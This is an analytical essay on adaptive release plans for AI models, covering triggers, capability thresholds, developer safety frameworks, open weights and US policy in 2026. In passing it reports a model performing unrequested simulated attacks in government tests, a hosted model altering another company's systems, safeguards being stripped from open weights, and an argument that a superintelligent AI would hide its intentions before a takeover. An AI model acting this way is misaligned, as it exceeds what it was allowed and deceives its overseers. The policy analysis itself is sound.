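A developer bases its release decision on current test results, defences and rivals, all of which may be different six months later. In an adaptive plan, the developer chooses a first action, lists the signals it will watch, sets a trigger value for each, and decides in advance what it will do if a signal reaches its trigger. NTIA cited work by Haasnoot and colleagues on "dynamic adaptive policy pathways" when it suggested revisable plans for AI.

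Flood defences show how such a plan works. A town that doesn't know how fast the sea will rise can build a low wall on foundations wide enough to carry a higher one. The town then measures the sea level every year and starts raising the wall when the water reaches an agreed mark. If the sea rises 1 centimetre a year and raising the wall takes 15 years, the mark has to be at least 15 centimetres below the level at which the low wall would fail.

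Responses to AI also take time. Suppose a government needs 12 months to set up better screening of DNA orders, and open models match closed ones after about four months. If the government starts when a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, an open model with that skill will be available for eight months before the screening is ready. The government therefore needs an earlier trigger, such as a closed model that can do most of the steps the skill involves.

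### An adaptive plan for one model

In the invented example with four options, staged release had the highest expected value if the chance of danger was between about 8 and 32 per cent. Open release was best below that range, and no release was best above it. A developer can use these break-even points as triggers. Here the developer starts with an estimate of 10 per cent, so it begins a staged release by giving a few customers hosted access. The other trigger values in the table are also invented.

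| Signal | Trigger | Agreed response | Possible once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of danger | Above 32% | End outside access | No |
| Estimated chance of danger | Below 8% in tests by two separate teams | Publish the weights | This is the step that nobody can undo |
| Accounts closed for serious misuse | More than 5 in a month | Accept only identified organisations as new customers | No |
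| A new way round the safeguards | One confirmed case | Replace the model with a corrected version | Only for users who choose to switch |
| Critical systems with patches installed | Under 60% when early access is due to end | Extend early access by four weeks | No |
| A rival's equivalent open model | Outside tests confirm it | Recalculate the marginal risk | Only for later releases |
| An attack traced to the model | One confirmed case | Warn likely targets and help them repair their systems | Yes |

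The plan requires more evidence for publishing the weights than for ending access. If the developer ends access by mistake, it loses some weeks of benefit and can reopen the service.

The developer should also allow for random variation when it sets triggers. Suppose a weekly count of suspicious requests has a 5 per cent chance of passing its trigger when nothing is wrong. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 26 weeks is 74 per cent. Waiting for two high weeks in a row reduces this to about 6 per cent, but delays the response to a real problem by at least a week.

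After a model's weights are published, governments have slightly more options than the developer. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that people would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on a cloud company's servers, and that an American ban could apply to both. Such a ban would stop many people from using a model as large as Kimi K3, but it would do little about a small model that people have already copied and can run on a laptop.

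Adaptive plans suit harms that start small. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that people should press for action in advance only if waiting for the first warning would be too late. He thinks the warning would come in time for criminal hacking with open models, but not for a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. With open weights, however, even a small first attack comes after the release, so the warning can improve decisions only about later models.

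### Capability thresholds

Most large developers already use a simple kind of trigger. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, published safety policies became common among AI companies after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These policies consist of if-then commitments, in which a company applies safeguards it chose beforehand if a model's abilities cross a threshold. The company might restrict access to verified users at a lower threshold and rule out public release at a higher one.

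With a threshold, staff know what to do before commercial pressure builds up. If the company publishes its scores, outsiders can also check whether it kept its word. But when a model is close to a fixed threshold, a small measurement error can decide whether it is released. Suppose a company will release a model only if it scores below 50 per cent on a test of 100 questions about dangerous skills. A model whose true ability is 52 per cent has about a 31 per cent chance of passing by scoring below 50, while one whose true ability is 48 per cent has a 38 per cent chance of failing. If the company ran three independent tests and reported only the lowest score, the first model's chance of passing would rise to 67 per cent.

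With 1,000 questions, each kind of error on a single test falls to about 10 per cent. The company can also set a stricter limit to allow for error. If it wants at most a 5 per cent chance of publishing a model whose true ability is 50 per cent, it should publish only models that score 41 or lower on the 100-question test. If a model scores slightly higher, the company could keep it on its servers while running more tests.

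Better measurement doesn't help with things the threshold leaves out, such as substitutes and the state of defences. In another invented example, three models have the same test score and the same 20 per cent chance of being dangerous:

| Situation (invented example) | Gain if safe | Loss if dangerous | Expected value of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, weak defences | 20 | 100 | -4 |
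| No substitute, defences that halve the loss | 20 | 50 | +6 |
| A public substitute that already brings most of the gain and harm | 5 | 10 | +2 |

A capability threshold treats all three alike, although the developer should withhold only the first. The developer could add conditions about defences and substitutes, but the rule would then be harder to check and easier for the developer to interpret in its own favour.

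Some thresholds are also hard to apply because tests can't show which side a model is on. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out that a model had crossed its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". A company therefore needs a rule for unclear results. It can act as if the model has crossed the threshold, or go ahead with the release until someone proves the danger. That choice may affect more releases than the exact position of the threshold.

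### How four developers treat release

Nearly all the policies companies had published by April 2026 set triggers for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but their responses to a trigger differ.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes the levels High and Critical. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*. It still released the model, but Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. A wider rollout began with selected organisations on September 3, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said it planned to expand access and loosen some of the cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

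OpenAI could give different users access to different functions of GPT-6 Astra because it runs the model behind its own filters. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with those filters off, in 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Anyone with the weights could run the model without the filters, so a developer that publishes the weights can't control access in this way, even if it attaches a set of rules.

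Anthropic has also widened access in steps. On June 2, 2026, it announced that it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Under Anthropic's current policy, its commitments to delay depend partly on what competitors do. In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, its chief executive mentions research on modular training as one promising way to make open models safer.

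Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI, the American testing centre, review their new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024. These reviews give developers outside evidence, but developers still need a rule for how to respond to a bad result.

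Meta's framework is the most explicitly favourable to open release of the four. *Our Open Source Approach* explains that Meta first identifies catastrophic outcomes, then sets thresholds based on how much a model would help someone cause them. Meta also considers benefits and treats outsiders' assessments of its open models as a way to learn about risk. This approach is closer to the expected-value calculation than a test score alone, but outsiders can't easily check how Meta weighs the benefits. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its framework, which didn't require one.

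Meta's plans for its Muse Spark models show why the form of release matters. During testing, Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, reached the internet through a vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, 2026, weeks after giving the public access to the model. Because Meta hosted version 1.1, it could still restrict or correct it, but it would lose that control over version 1.2, whose weights it planned to publish. MacCarthy argues that version 1.2 needs tests at least as rigorous as those for version 1.1.

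These policies can lead to opposite decisions about similar models. In 2025 Anthropic flagged a potentially high weapons risk in Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks aren't equivalent to Anthropic's risk tests. R1 may therefore not have been as dangerous, but nobody had applied a common standard to both models.

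### NTIA's advice and American policy since 2024

In 2024 NTIA found that models were changing too fast to tell whether open weights did more harm than good. It advised the government to monitor the evidence and not restrict open weights yet. That makes sense if early harms are small and the government can act before a much more dangerous model appears. A Johns Hopkins University response to NTIA's consultation proposed that the government prepare export controls for open models with dangerous biological abilities, so that it could impose the controls if necessary.

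An adaptive plan needs a trigger for action as well as monitoring. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that government bodies recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear way to decide when to use it. Without a trigger, officials can always justify waiting for more evidence.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary review before release and ruled out mandatory approval. Developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days. A classified test sets the threshold for including a model in the review. Mondaq notes that the order has no criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

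The framework that followed covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August, officials told companies they were considering adding open ones (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The exemption is hard to defend because releasing open weights is harder to reverse. If the review misses a danger in a hosted model, the developer can still respond after release, but for open weights the 30 days before release may be the last chance to act.

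Reviewers can test an altered version of an open model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to learn what the model could do without safeguards. Supporters of the exemption can argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because attackers will remove them, and testing an altered version is a better response to this than MacCarthy's. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, but this is weak because a developer can shut down a fine-tuning service.

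The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* raises the stronger objection that foreign open models will stay available whatever American policy restricts. It adds that would-be weapon makers also need expertise, materials and laboratories. These points count against banning American releases of models with foreign equivalents, but not against a 30-day test, which could show whether an equivalent exists.

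Since then, American policy has relied mainly on companies policing themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a voluntary accord that six companies signed on September 29, which included internal controls and outside audits. On December 3, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

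A federal task force must also make recommendations by early February, within 120 days of October 4. One group of business leaders wants the government to have the power to halt catastrophically risky deployments (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In early December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models because of benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A rule that specified the evidence needed to stop a release could meet part of both demands, because the government could act when that evidence existed and other models would stay available.

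### Tiers, delays and schedules

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release in a publication from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only researchers with checked credentials download it, as some biomedical databases do. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

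This proposal lets people learn about a model before they release its weights, which can't be undone. It assumes that vetted researchers won't leak the weights and will find the important dangers. If the tests are too strict, they will keep the model from people who would have benefited from it, particularly those without the credentials to get early access.

Another possible rule is to publish a model only once it trails the best closed models by a set time. By then, people will have used stronger closed models for months and may have discovered the worst kinds of misuse. But the rule doesn't account for how dangerous the model is. Suppose a closed model becomes able to guide an amateur through making a virus in January. Under a six-month rule, a developer could publish an equivalent in July, whether or not governments had improved their defences. The rule might also change little for hacking,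 because AISI estimates that the leading open models are already four to seven months behind closed ones.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American AI companies publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. In return, they would get the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute argues that American open releases are now too irregular for developers to plan around. Chinese open models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones.

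A schedule helps customers, but it creates pressure to pass each model on time. The trade would work best if a company kept its legal protection even when a model failed the evaluation. Otherwise the company would have a strong reason to choose a lenient evaluator or publish a model too weak to be useful. The institute acknowledges that the models must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones but still safe to publish, and thinks the range that meets both conditions may be narrow.

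| Proposal | How people would learn | What must remain changeable | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor before restricting | From models already public | Rules for later models | Victims of a dangerous release |
| Tiered release | From tests and vetted researchers | Access below the open tier | Users kept waiting, or victims if weights leak |
| Publish behind the frontier | From use of stronger closed models | The length of the delay | Victims if it is too short, users if it is too long |
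| Scheduled release | From an independent evaluation each time | The publication date | Victims if the evaluation misses a danger |

Monitoring is reasonable for models if society could absorb the worst harm they are likely to cause. Tiered release is better for models near a catastrophic threshold, because lessons from published models would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. A government could also combine the proposals, for example by scheduling evaluations and using the results to decide which tier a model enters.

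### What a release memorandum should record

To follow an adaptive plan, a developer has to remember why it made the original decision. A release memorandum would record the reasons before the release, so that the developer can't later adjust them to fit the outcome. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* similarly proposes that evaluators state their assumptions about attackers before testing, as medical researchers register a trial's analysis plan before they see the data.

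A short memorandum for the model in the adaptive plan might contain these entries:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Decision and alternatives | Hosted access for a few customers; the company also considered open release, wider hosting and no release |
| Groups affected | Customers, hospitals that need to run their own model, software maintainers, and people in any country who could be victims of an attack |
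| Assumed attackers | Two people with biology degrees, $50,000 and one year |
| Evidence | A 10% estimate of danger, with a test that catches 80% of dangerous models still to come |
| Substitutes and defences | No equivalent open model; half of DNA suppliers screen orders |
| Time horizon | Two years, with a review every three months |
| Events that reopen the decision | Any trigger in the plan, or a new training method that raises the test score by 5 points |
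| Responsibility | The names of those who decided, and any dissenting views |

The time horizon can change the answer, as it does in Commey's baseline, where release helps attackers more at first and defenders more later.

The entry on attackers also matters, because a test that assumes two graduates with $50,000 gives little information about what a state laboratory could do. If the company later learns that a well-funded group is interested in the model, it should reopen the decision even if the test score hasn't changed. If the weights are already published, reopening the decision can still lead to warnings, better defences and a different decision about the next version.

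The company should publish as much of the memorandum as it safely can. It may have to leave out details that would help an attacker, but it can usually reveal the options it considered, the groups it counted and the date of the next review.

### Who may accept risk on behalf of others?

A memorandum can show that a company decided carefully, but it doesn't give the company the right to expose other people to danger. Shareholders agree to risk their own money, but people who might catch an engineered virus haven't agreed to that risk, and they may live in countries where nobody uses the model. Those who gain can't compensate the people who die, even if the total benefits exceed the total harms.

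OpenAI argues that democratic governments should make AI safety decisions, and has called for mandatory CAISI tests before the most powerful models are released. The Decoder points out that such reviews would also favour large, well-funded companies and could restrict cheaper Chinese competitors. OpenAI's argument could still be right, since voters can remove a government that takes too many risks, which they can't do with a company's board.

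A decision by an elected government isn't automatically legitimate, because voters can't hold officials responsible for a rule they have never seen. The White House did not plan to publish its review framework, and Axios reported that companies it hadn't invited to the August meetings still didn't know what the framework contained. The test for hacking ability is classified for understandable reasons, but officials could publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners without helping attackers.

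No national government represents everyone at risk, either. Özcan and colleagues note that 64 signatories endorsed a declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not, and the declaration didn't address the specific risks of advanced open models. A worldwide vote on each model is unrealistic, but governments could at least agree on which abilities should bar any developer from publishing a model, and give other countries' testing institutes access to models before release.

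People who want a model withheld also impose a risk on others, such as hospitals and small companies that would have run it themselves. These groups should have a say too. Their losses are usually easier to reverse than deaths. This is a reason to give potential victims more protection, but not a veto over every release.

Liability can make those who take a risk pay for some of the harm. Jay Clayton, who heads the federal task force, said in October that developers are responsible if their products hack other people's websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also said the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. Liability is easier to apply to a company's own agents than to open weights that a stranger has altered. A company also could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, so for the largest risks a public body has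 to decide before the release.
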